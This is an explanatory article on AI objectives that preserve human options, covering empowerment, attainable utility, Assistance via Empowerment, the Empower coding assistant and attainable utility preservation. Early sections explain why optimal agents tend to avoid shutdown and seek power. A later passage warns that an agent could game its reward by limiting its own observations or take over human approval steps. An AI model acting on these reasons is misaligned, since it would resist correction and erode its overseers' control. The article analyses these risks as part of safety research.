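# AI objectives that preserve human options rather than the agent's own

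## What does it mean for an AI agent to preserve human options?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue an objective. Most attempts to make such agents safe try to match that objective to what people want. Other proposals have the agent keep people able to reach many different goals, whichever ones they turn out to have. A household robot built this way could clear a blocked hallway without knowing which room the resident is heading for, and it would have a reason not to throw away the only key to a room that nobody is using.

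The proposals rest on the observation that options have value even before people know how they will use them. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) begins with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't worked out how their lives might go with and without it. Similarly, people prefer freedom to prison, whatever they would do with the freedom.

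### Why open options serve most goals

An agent can expect to do better when it has more outcomes to choose from. Suppose the value of each outcome to the agent is a random number between 0 and 1. With one outcome available, the agent can expect 1/2. With two, it can choose the better one, which averages 2/3, and with three the average rises to 3/4. These averages don't depend on what the outcomes are. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) builds on this idea by defining an agent's power as how well it could do from its current state, averaged over many possible goals.

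They then prove a more general result by a swapping argument. Suppose an agent must choose between two branches, and the right branch contains a copy of everything on the left plus something extra. For any goal that makes left the best choice, swapping the rewards of the matching outcomes produces a goal that makes right the best choice. Some other goals also favour right but have no left-favouring counterpart, so right is best under more goals than left. Shutdown is usually like the left branch, because it leads to only one final state. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost ends at a single game-over screen, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of long-run situations. For an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run, staying alive is therefore best under most of the scoring rules one could attach to the game.

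*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary decision theory. If one situation offers every prospect that another does, plus others, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose the first, and it may give something up or take a risk to get there. Survival fits this pattern because a destroyed agent has only one prospect left, which a surviving agent could usually get by doing nothing. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power fit the pattern less closely.

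None of this shows that real agents will seize power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but that does not mean Thorstad would rob a bank if certain of getting away with it, because other things matter too. Turner and colleagues note that their theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite, fully observable environments, and that designers do not pick reward functions at random. Tarsney thinks the argument is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may predict little in a world with many other agents, where seeking power is risky and has other drawbacks.

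These are good objections to a forecast of catastrophe, but they don't refute the claim that power is useful to an agent, which is what matters here. A capable agent has a standing reason to gather power for itself. Its other values may or may not outweigh that reason, and its designers have to account for it.

An agent that does not know what a person wants can usually still help her by widening her options, since more options are useful for most of the goals she might have. Changing only whose options the objective counts has a large effect on the agent's behaviour. Turner and colleagues cite earlier studies in which artificial agents behaved as adversaries when they minimised a human's control over the future, and as helpers when they maximised it.

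### States, actions and a model of the person

To turn this into an objective, researchers need a model of the world that a computer can work with. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. An action is something the person or the agent can do in a state. For each state and each combination of their actions, the model gives the probability of every possible next state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state.

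A person's policy depends on her goal, so some proposals add a goal-conditioned human policy, a model of how a person would act for each goal she might have. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, treat a goal as a condition on the world, such as "the kitchen is warm", and represent it by the set of states in which the condition holds. For each possible goal, their agent works out how the person would behave and how likely she would be to succeed, without knowing or guessing which goal she actually has. Heitzig and Potham construct a goal-based measure of human power from those probabilities.

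The model can account for bounded rationality, meaning that people make mistakes, lack information and cannot weigh every option. Turner and colleagues use a lottery to explain why this matters. Some policy has you buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They also describe a choice between two corridors. The left one leads to two places that anyone could find. The right one has an astronomically large number of doors, of which one leads to a third place, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. A perfect planner therefore has more options on the right, while anyone who has to try the doors has more on the left.

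### Empowerment

The oldest of the measures, empowerment, does not refer to goals. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 to measure how much a person's or agent's actions can determine what happens next. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between actions and later states. This is the same quantity as channel capacity, the most information that a noisy line can reliably carry, with actions as the message and the environment as the line.

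Mutual information is a difference between two uncertainties:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the entropy of the later state S, which is an observer's uncertainty about S measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action A. The difference, H(S) − H(S | A), is larger when the action has more influence on the later state. Empowerment is the largest value of this difference across all probability distributions over the available actions.

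If a person can reliably bring about any one of k outcomes, her action determines the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is largest, at log₂ k, when she picks each outcome equally often. Two such outcomes give 1 bit, and eight give 3 bits. A single outcome gives 0 bits, no matter how many actions lead to it.

Now take two buttons, one for a green light and one for a red light, each of which produces the other colour 10% of the time. By symmetry the best mix is to press each button half the time. Before anyone knows which button she pressed, the two colours are equally likely, so H(S) is 1 bit. Knowing the button leaves a 90–10 uncertainty:

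H(S | A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The difference is about 0.53 bits, so an error rate of one in ten removes nearly half of the person's influence. At one in two, the buttons give her no influence at all. This shortcut doesn't work for less regular kinds of noise. Salge and colleagues describe the usual method for those, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which adjusts the mix of actions step by step until it approaches the maximum.

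The mixing is only a way to score a state and doesn't assume that the person will act at random. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls empowerment "a measure of possibility, not actual reward". The measure also needs a horizon, which is the number of steps to look ahead. In the maze that first illustrated empowerment, the agent can step in four directions or stay put, and its empowerment over n steps is the logarithm of the number of squares it could end up on. The horizon is a free choice, and it can matter a good deal. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which the value differs between even and odd numbers of steps, so it never converges as the horizon grows.

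### Attainable utility

Attainable utility is how well someone could achieve a given goal from the present situation if they tried. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, identifies it with the optimal value function of a reward function, which gives the reward that the best possible policy would be expected to collect from each state. Attainable utility gives a state one number per goal, where empowerment gives it only one, so a designer who wants a single score has to decide which goals to include and how to combine them. In the example of the two faulty buttons, the goals "green" and "red" each have an attainable utility of 0.9 if getting the colour is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0.

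The two measures can disagree badly. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three moves, and a robot that decides which of her controls work. In the first setting, she can operate a board of seven switches, but every route to a goal is blocked. Each move can flip any one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. In the second setting, the switches are frozen and the routes are open. She can reach any one of the four goals on the first, second or third move, or reach none, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment therefore chooses the first setting, where she can't reach any of her goals, over the second, where she can reach whichever one she has.

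Counting only the outcomes that people care about still requires an assumption about their goals. One of Tarsney's proofs uses a choice that can be restated as one between two restaurants, each with four dishes. At the first, a diner rules out one dish and gets one of the other three at random. At the second, she names a dish and gets it half the time; otherwise she gets one of the other three at random. A diner with one dangerous allergy is better off at the first, where she can always avoid the dish, than at the second, where her chance of avoiding it is at best five in six. A diner who likes only one dish is better off at the second, where her chance of getting it is one in two instead of one in three. Empowerment is about 0.42 bits at the first restaurant and 0.21 at the second for both diners. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with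 unknown goals will tend to choose. "More options" has a clear meaning when one set of options contains the other. In other cases, any single score depends on an assumption about what people are likely to want.

Attainable utility can also fail to reflect a loss in a person's ability to get what she wants. Suppose someone swaps the wires so that each button always gives the colour opposite to its label. Empowerment rises to a full bit, because the button now determines the colour. The attainable utility of either colour rises to 1, because the best policy is to press the button labelled with the other colour. But a person who trusts the labels gets the wrong colour every time. Her loss shows up only if the calculation uses the goal-conditioned human policy instead of the best possible one.

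### Three aims

An agent can take people's options into account with different aims. An example in *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) helps to distinguish them. A robot operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person to pass through, B and C lead to different places, and D leads to the same place as C. The person wants to go through C.

Goal inference means estimating from behaviour or instructions what a person wants, then helping with that. Assistance games, the best-known formal version, treat the person and the agent as partners who share one reward function that only the person knows. When the agent's estimate is right, few approaches work better, because all of the help goes where the person needs it. When the estimate is wrong, the help is misdirected, as when a robot misjudges which door a person wants and opens the wrong one. Du and colleagues list two ways this can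 happen: the agent's model of how people act may be mistaken, or its list of candidate goals may not include the true one.

Raising human options means acting so that the person can reach more than before. The robot opens B and C but leaves A and D shut, since opening them would not let her reach anywhere new. It can do this without any information that she wanted C. Du and colleagues trained agents on this principle, and Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani had earlier proposed human empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics.

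The more modest aim is to avoid reducing human options. The agent may do whatever job it has, as long as it doesn't remove options that people would otherwise have had. Judging this requires a baseline for comparison, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. An agent that always does nothing meets this aim perfectly but helps no one, so designers give the agent another task and add a penalty for reducing human options.

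The best-known penalty, attainable utility preservation, measures the agent's own ability to reach various goals. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan objected to Turner that when a robot breaks a vase, the problem is that the owner can no longer use it, whatever the robot could have done with it. Turner agreed that the penalty measures the robot's ability largely for convenience, because a designer knows what actions a robot can take but would find it hard to specify a human's. Turner hoped that the robot's ability and people's ability would rise and fall together, so that if the robot could still do the right thing and people could still correct it, their losses would be limited.

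The central difficulty for all three aims, especially the second, is that an agent powerful enough to widen people's options can also narrow them. In the switchboard example, one setting gives the person everything she might want, the other gives her nothing, and the robot chooses between them. One person's power does not always come at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza each have complete control over the toppings as long as all the others would give way to any suggestion. But that control lasts only while the others remain willing to defer, and a person whose options depend on a powerful agent likewise keeps them only while the agent is willing to defer to her.

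## How can an agent help someone without knowing their goal?

A designer can train an agent to help someone by rewarding it when that person's empowerment increases. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to prefer the ones that earn more reward. The reward doesn't depend on what the person wants, so the agent can learn to help without finding out. Computing empowerment exactly requires searching over every mix of action sequences, which is too slow for anything much larger than a small grid. The main methods differ mostly in what they compute instead.

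### Assistance via Empowerment

Du and colleagues describe a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the other end, or it could clear a path and let her walk. They wanted a robot that clears the path, so that the person remains the one who acts. Their method, Assistance via Empowerment, adds a term to the agent's reward:

R = R_original + c × E_human

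R_original covers whatever the agent should do regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the agent's estimate of the person's empowerment in her current state, and the coefficient c sets how much weight that estimate gets. The agent has no model of how she decides and treats her moves only as part of how the world changes.

On a small grid, the agent can estimate empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. Counting doesn't work in a continuous world such as a flight simulator, where almost every sequence ends somewhere slightly different. Du and colleagues therefore had their agent simulate a few random action sequences from the current state and measure the variance of the end states.

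Variance is quick to compute, but it measures distance as well as choice. Someone who can reach either of two places, 10 metres to the left or 10 metres to the right, has 1 bit of empowerment, and if she picks each equally often, the variance of her position is 100. Someone who can reach any of five spots a metre apart has 2.3 bits and a variance of 2. Noise can also distort the measure. A strong wind raises the variance by scattering where the person ends up, but it leaves her with less control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that using variance in place of empowerment assumes weak noise that is about the same everywhere. They checked it on a pendulum whose true empowerment is known, and both measures were highest when the pendulum was upright.

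### Comparison with goal inference

To compare this approach with goal inference, Du and colleagues simulated a person on a grid who heads straight for a goal but can't move the heavy blocks around her. A robot can push the blocks and see where she is, but it can't see her goal. In some trials two blocks trap her in a corner, and in others four blocks surround her in the centre. The goal-inferring robot keeps a list of candidate goals and updates their probabilities after each move she makes. A trial fails if she hasn't reached her goal after 1,000 steps.

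The table gives the success rate over 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

| Robot's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
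| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Variance substitute | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
| Robot that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

With a short and correct list, goal inference always succeeded, and it was faster than empowerment. With a wrong or very long list it often failed, always because the robot pushed a block onto the square that the person was trying to reach. She then walked up to the block and waited, and because she had stopped moving, the robot learned nothing more about her goal. The empowerment robot avoided this because it didn't act on a guess about her goal. It was slower, though. The step counts make goal inference in the centre look better than it was, because they leave out the trials in which the person never arrived.

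Goal inference can't recover if the robot's list of candidate goals omits the person's real one. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's earlier probability by how well that candidate explains the person's latest action, so a goal that starts at zero probability stays at zero. But the simulated person also made the robot's task unusually hard, because a real person with a block on her goal would point at it or complain. Du and colleagues observe that a robot could combine the two methods, because raising the person's empowerment when a block is on her goal would move it away.

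Goal inference has also improved since 2020. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), which aims to solve larger assistance games, earlier work mostly used small grids and around ten or fewer possible reward parameters. Many formulations still begin with a set of candidates. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot helping with a block-building task keeps probabilities over two target shapes. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) tests a method that infers the goals of people steering a robot. In its user study, 11 of 12 participants preferred the method to two rival assistants and to steering without help. Participants complained that one of the rivals "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Bad guesses therefore bother real users as well as simulated ones, but users can prefer having help when the guesses are better. The grid experiment shows that empowerment is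 safer than goal inference with a bad list of goals, but not how empowerment would compare with a system that guesses well.

### The lunar lander

Du and colleagues then tested the variance substitute with people, using the video game Lunar Lander. The player steers a landing craft with one main thruster and two side thrusters, and must land it between two flags at a random site. Most people find this very hard. A software copilot receives the player's commands and can replace a command only when it rates that command worse than the best available one by more than a set margin. The copilot also receives the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 commands, but not the location of the flags.

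Both versions of the copilot earned a reward for landing at the right site. One version also earned a bonus for the variance of the craft's final position over ten random simulations. The experiment therefore tested whether the bonus improves a copilot that is already rewarded for landing. The bonus had to be small, because a copilot that gives it too much weight keeps the craft hovering. The best coefficient for the bonus, in a range from 0.00001 to 10, was 0.001.

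The bonus helped three of the four simulated pilots. A pilot that gave the wrong command 30% of the time landed successfully in 11.6% of games when flying alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with a copilot that had the bonus. A pilot that did nothing and one that never used the main thruster also landed more often with the bonus. The bonus made almost no difference for a pilot that tended to repeat its previous command (38.4% without it, 37.3% with it).

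Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, after 25 games of practice. They didn't know how the copilots differed, and the order varied between people, partly to cancel out any improvement with practice. They landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the bonus copilot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the bonus copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale).

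Players' sense of control improved less clearly. They rated the bonus copilot 4.7 for leaving them enough control over the craft and the ordinary one 3.6, but this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of questions. Players commented that the craft was steadier and slower but responded less to the side thrusters. The variance measure could not have captured that loss, because it describes what can happen to the craft, which the player and the copilot steer together. The copilot roughly doubled what players could achieve, partly by taking over some of the steering.

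### Learning by watching

Both versions of Assistance via Empowerment need a simulator in which the agent can try out random actions. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) proposed a helper that can learn from watching another agent, the leader. The helper's reward is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps, the entropy of the leader's state n steps ahead, or the entropy of the leader's next action, which takes the least computation. The experiments used artificial agents as leaders. In one grid, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open so that the leader could reach an apple, provided the helper looked far enough ahead. In another, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper with a short horizon blocked the entrance because a dead end offers few moves,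 and so kept the leader from the one option it needed. Assistance via Empowerment was erratic on the same grids. It opened the door with a horizon of 3 but not with 1 or 12, and blocked the corridor with 3 and 12. In a foraging game that required two agents to cooperate, the new helper did about as well as one that earned the same reward as the leader. In a game of tag, helpers that protected the leader's choices were better at keeping it from being caught than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the measure of choice gave the helpers feedback at every step instead of only when a pursuer made a catch.

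### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, changed the quantity itself. Empowerment is the most influence that any mix of actions could give a person. Effective empowerment is the influence of the actions she really takes. It is the mutual information between her current action and a later state, given how she and the agent both behave, added up over time:

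E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is her action at time t, sₜ is the state at that time, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. The number γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the future counts. After each step, the look-ahead stops with probability 1 − γ, so it averages ten steps when γ = 0.9. Because the formula adds up both present and future influence, the agent has a reason to act now to give the person more influence later. A version that raised her influence only at the next step did far worse.

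Unlike ordinary empowerment, effective empowerment depends on how often a person chooses each action. If she has two reliable buttons, one for a green light and one for a red light, her ordinary empowerment is 1 bit whatever she does. Her effective empowerment is 0.47 bits if she presses green nine times out of ten, and zero if she always presses green, even though she could press red at any time. This is because an action can't carry more information than its own entropy, and an action that an observer can predict with certainty has zero entropy.

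The change lets an agent estimate effective empowerment from recorded behaviour, without having to work out how else the person might behave. It also stops the agent from giving her credit for options she would never find, such as buying the winning lottery ticket. But effective empowerment still measures influence, not success. If a person trusts the labels on the miswired buttons from the first section and wants each colour half the time, she has a full bit of effective empowerment but never gets the colour she wants.

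### Estimating influence by matching pairs

Myers and colleagues estimate this quantity with contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. They collect many moments from recorded interaction, each paired with a state that came later. They then shuffle the later states and train the networks to match each moment with its own later state. One network takes the state and both parties' actions as input, a second takes the state and only the robot's action, and a third takes the later state. Each network produces a list of numbers, and the score for a moment and a later state is the inner product of their lists (the sum of their entry-by-entry products).

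To match well, the networks have to give high scores to later states that the moment makes more likely. With enough training, the score approaches the logarithm of how much more likely the later state is after this moment than it is in general, up to a constant. Subtracting the score that leaves out the person's action from the score that includes it gives

log [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

plus a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. The average of this logarithm is the mutual information.

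For example, the faulty buttons from the first section each produce the other colour 10% of the time. Before the person presses anything, each colour has probability 0.5. If she presses green and green appears, the logarithm is log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If red appears, it is log₂(0.1 / 0.5), or about −2.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits, which matches the exact calculation.

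The agent's reward is the difference between the scores. Training alternates between improving the networks on new recordings and improving the agent's behaviour with the latest estimates. The method therefore needs no simulator or model of the person, but the agent must see her actions, and it learns by trial and error while working with her. Myers and colleagues assume that the agent and the person see the same state. They warn that an agent able to limit its own observations might learn to raise its reward that way instead of by helping.

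### When influence implies reward

For an agent like this to be useful, more influence has to leave people better off by their own standards. Myers and colleagues prove a result of this kind:

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

J is the person's reward, averaged over the goals she might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The coefficient β measures how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 she would act at random, and as β rises she more strongly favours the actions worth most to her. When β equals e (about 2.72), an effective empowerment of 0.04 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.2, and 0.09 guarantees at least 0.3.

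The proof relies on her goals, even though the agent never estimates them. If the look-ahead is long enough, the direct effect of a single action has faded by the time the later state arrives, so her action is informative about that state only through what it reveals about her goal. Her actions reveal much about her goal only if some of them are worth much more to her than others. If they all served her equally well, she would act at random and her actions would reveal nothing. Large effective empowerment over a long horizon therefore implies that her choices are helping her achieve her goal.

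How much this shows depends on the assumptions. One is that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, so every part of the world is equally likely to matter to her. This rules out the switchboard described by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, where a person has only four goals and hundreds of switch settings do nothing for her. For other distributions of goals, Myers and colleagues say the objective needs correcting to favour the states people are more likely to care about. A designer can't make that correction without knowing something about what people want. Another assumption is that she can reach every state, given enough time. This doesn't fit well with a world in which the agent can destroy the only key to a room, or in which she can die. She must also choose according to the real value of her actions given what the agent is doing, which excludes the person who trusts mislabelled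 buttons.

Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only a minimum average reward. An agent could raise a person's effective empowerment from 0.04 to 0.09, which lifts the guaranteed minimum from 0.2 to 0.3, while the person's actual average reward fell from 0.6 to 0.4. So the theorem gives a reason to expect the objective to help, but it doesn't prove that every increase in effective empowerment does.

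### Results in the kitchen

Myers and colleagues first returned to the grid with movable blocks. With two blocks, their method and Assistance via Empowerment eventually performed about equally well, though Assistance via Empowerment learned faster. With five, seven or ten blocks, their method did much better, and Assistance via Empowerment did worse than a robot moving at random.

They then used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, in which the agent carries ingredients and dishes around a kitchen while its partner cooks. The partner was a program trained to imitate people. For a comparison with goal inference, they included an agent that estimates the partner's reward from its behaviour and then tries to maximise it. Higher scores are better:

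| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Assistance via Empowerment | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment came first in every kitchen, beating the random agent by 21% to 40%. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the agent learned to wait until its partner had put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot. A second pot was nearly full, but filling it would have done less to increase the effect of the partner's last action.

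The reward-inferring agent did no better than the random one in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so comparing against it is a poor test of what goal inference can do. The experiment shows that the newer estimate works in settings where simulating random actions fails. Because every partner was a program, the results don't show how real people would fare.

### Training a coding assistant to stop

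The next method, Empower, works with text. Coding assistants use a language model, a program trained to predict text, to suggest how a programmer's code might continue. A long suggestion often starts well and then builds in a wrong assumption, which the programmer who accepts it has to find and fix. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

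Training starts from finished programs. The method picks a random point in a program and treats everything before it as what the programmer has written so far. A language model then estimates how likely the text that follows is, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η

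The threshold η is a number that the designer chooses. The rule is the same as requiring the probability of the whole continuation to stay above 2^(−η). With η = 1, the cut-off is 0.5. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3:

| Token | Its probability | Probability of everything so far | −log₂ of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
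| 3 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 2.11 |

The assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. A suggestion can also end without a surprising token, because small uncertainties add up. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the continuation would stop after six, because the probability of all seven is 0.48. This calculation is done only when choosing the training examples. After training, the assistant produces such suggestions directly.

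The link to effective empowerment is that, as the green button illustrated, an action can't carry more information about the future than its own entropy. If an observer can almost always predict what the programmer will type next, typing it gives her almost no influence over the finished program, and she loses little if the assistant types it for her. But an action that is hard to predict may also have little influence. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. Ellis and colleagues call the estimate rough. It uses a single sample of text, and it replaces the programmer's probabilities with those of a language model that hasn't seen the problem she is solving.

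### Tests with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested Empower on 554 competitive programming problems, with a larger language model simulating the programmer. At each turn, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. A language model also wrote the training programs, one attempted solution to each of 4,138 problems. They set the threshold η to 0.32, which puts the cut-off at 0.80, so the assistant in the worked example would have stopped after two tokens.

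The comparison included untrained assistants, with and without a limit on suggestion length, and assistants trained to suggest a fixed or random number of tokens. The table shows the share of problems where the final program passed every test. The assistants were small versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and the programmer was a larger Llama or Google's Gemma.

| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Empower | Trained to suggest 20 tokens | Best of the comparison assistants |
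|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |

Empower had the highest pass rate in all six pairings. The 2025 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports an average gain of 192%, but that number matches only the first row's comparison with the assistant trained to suggest 20 tokens. Against the best alternative in that row, the gain is 66%. In the second row, it is two percentage points, about the standard error of each figure. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the 192% and reports only the results with human users.

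Shorter suggestions alone don't explain the gains. When the larger Llama was the programmer, it accepted suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens more often than it accepted Empower's, but fewer of the resulting programs worked. Empower also did best on a score that gives a correct program less credit the more text the programmer had to read and write.

The experiment has no condition in which the simulated programmer works alone. The programmer was a larger model than the assistant, and a bad suggestion can put a mistake into a program that would otherwise have been correct, so some of Empower's advantage over the other assistants may come from doing less damage. That would still be a good reason to prefer Empower, but it wouldn't show that the programmer could do more with Empower than alone.

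### Eighteen programmers

The user study compared an Empower assistant with an untrained one limited to 20 tokens. Eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first. η was 4 in this study, which lowers the cut-off to 1/16, so the assistant in the worked example would have suggested all four tokens. Ellis and colleagues chose this setting and the comparison assistant because people in a pilot study tended to prefer them.

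Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. The reported p-value of 0.015 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.03. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the other assistant, and later deleted 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 12.9.

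Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333 from the other assistant, and they were about half as long. Given the acceptance rates, each person accepted an average of roughly 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. People therefore preferred the assistant that contributed less, which supports the idea that programmers like to make the decisions themselves, though they may simply dislike interruptions.

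The study doesn't report whether people solved more problems with either assistant, so the evidence that Empower helps real programmers rests mainly on what they liked and accepted. Those are weak signs of empowerment, because people may well enjoy an assistant that leaves them with less influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the risk of giving users a distorted picture of reality, or of leading them to judge or act in ways that weren't true to their own values. Severe cases came up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations where the risk was greater.

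### From code to human power

Empower's main contribution is a version of the objective that can be computed easily enough to train a language model, using only existing text. The experiments don't establish whether it protects human power more generally. The assistant could only propose text, which the programmer could reject or delete. It had no way to gain control over her, so the results can't show how an agent with this objective would behave if it could.

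They also don't show what happens when a person's options depend on other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that earlier experiments of this kind mostly involved one assistant and one simulated user, and it studies cases in which helping the user harms a bystander. Heitzig and Potham, whose 2026 proposal continues this work, object that channel capacity also ignores people's mistakes and whether people reach their goals.

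The stopping rule has another weakness, which is easy to miss in coding. It treats a choice as unimportant if a language model can predict it, but a prediction that is right for most people may be wrong for a particular person. Suppose 95% of programmers would sort a list from smallest to largest, but this one wants the reverse. The assistant will tend to suggest the usual order, and she has to notice and change it. In a code editor, that takes a few keystrokes. The mistake would be more serious if the assistant had already acted on its prediction, and Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that automatically take an action when they can predict that the person would have taken it.

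Approvals are the hardest case for that extension. Suppose an agent prepares payments and its owner approves 99 out of every 100. Her decision is so predictable that its entropy is only about 0.08 bits, so by this measure she loses almost no influence if the agent approves the payments for her. But the approval step exists so that she can stop the one payment she would refuse, and an agent that took over the step would remove that ability while saving her 99 clicks.

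## How can an agent be penalised for reducing what people can achieve?

A designer can discourage an agent from taking over decisions such as payment approvals by leaving its task unchanged and reducing its reward when it takes an ability away from people. The designer then has to choose whose abilities to measure, for which goals, and what to compare them with.

### Attainable utility preservation

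In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) assume that designers will get an agent's reward wrong at first and correct it later. Designers can redirect a factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but if it has already broken expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. Turner and colleagues therefore want the agent to stay able to pursue whatever goal its designers give it next.

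Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary goals that the agent never has to pursue. For each one the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the reward it could expect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then did as well as possible. It compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

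R is the reward for the task, and λ sets how severe the penalty is. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals. Suppose there are three such goals, worth 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 to the agent if it does nothing, so the scale is their total, 2. Pushing a crate into a corner would change them to 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3. The changes add up to 0.6, which is 0.3 after dividing by the scale. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses about 0.2 of reward, so it pushes the crate only if doing so gains more than that.

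The auxiliary goals in the experiments assigned random numbers to states and contained no information about what the designers cared about. The standard number of goals was thirty, but five were enough. Turner and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between abilities, because an agent that has wrecked its surroundings is worse at most things. A follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), applied the method to larger simulated worlds. Turner said on AXRP that a single auxiliary goal was enough there, and that the agent sometimes did its task better than one with no penalty.

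The 2019 experiments used five small grids, each built to expose one kind of bad behaviour. The table compares an ordinary agent, the full method and three versions that each change one design choice.

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Full method | Compared with the starting state | Compared with never having acted | Only losses penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
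| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
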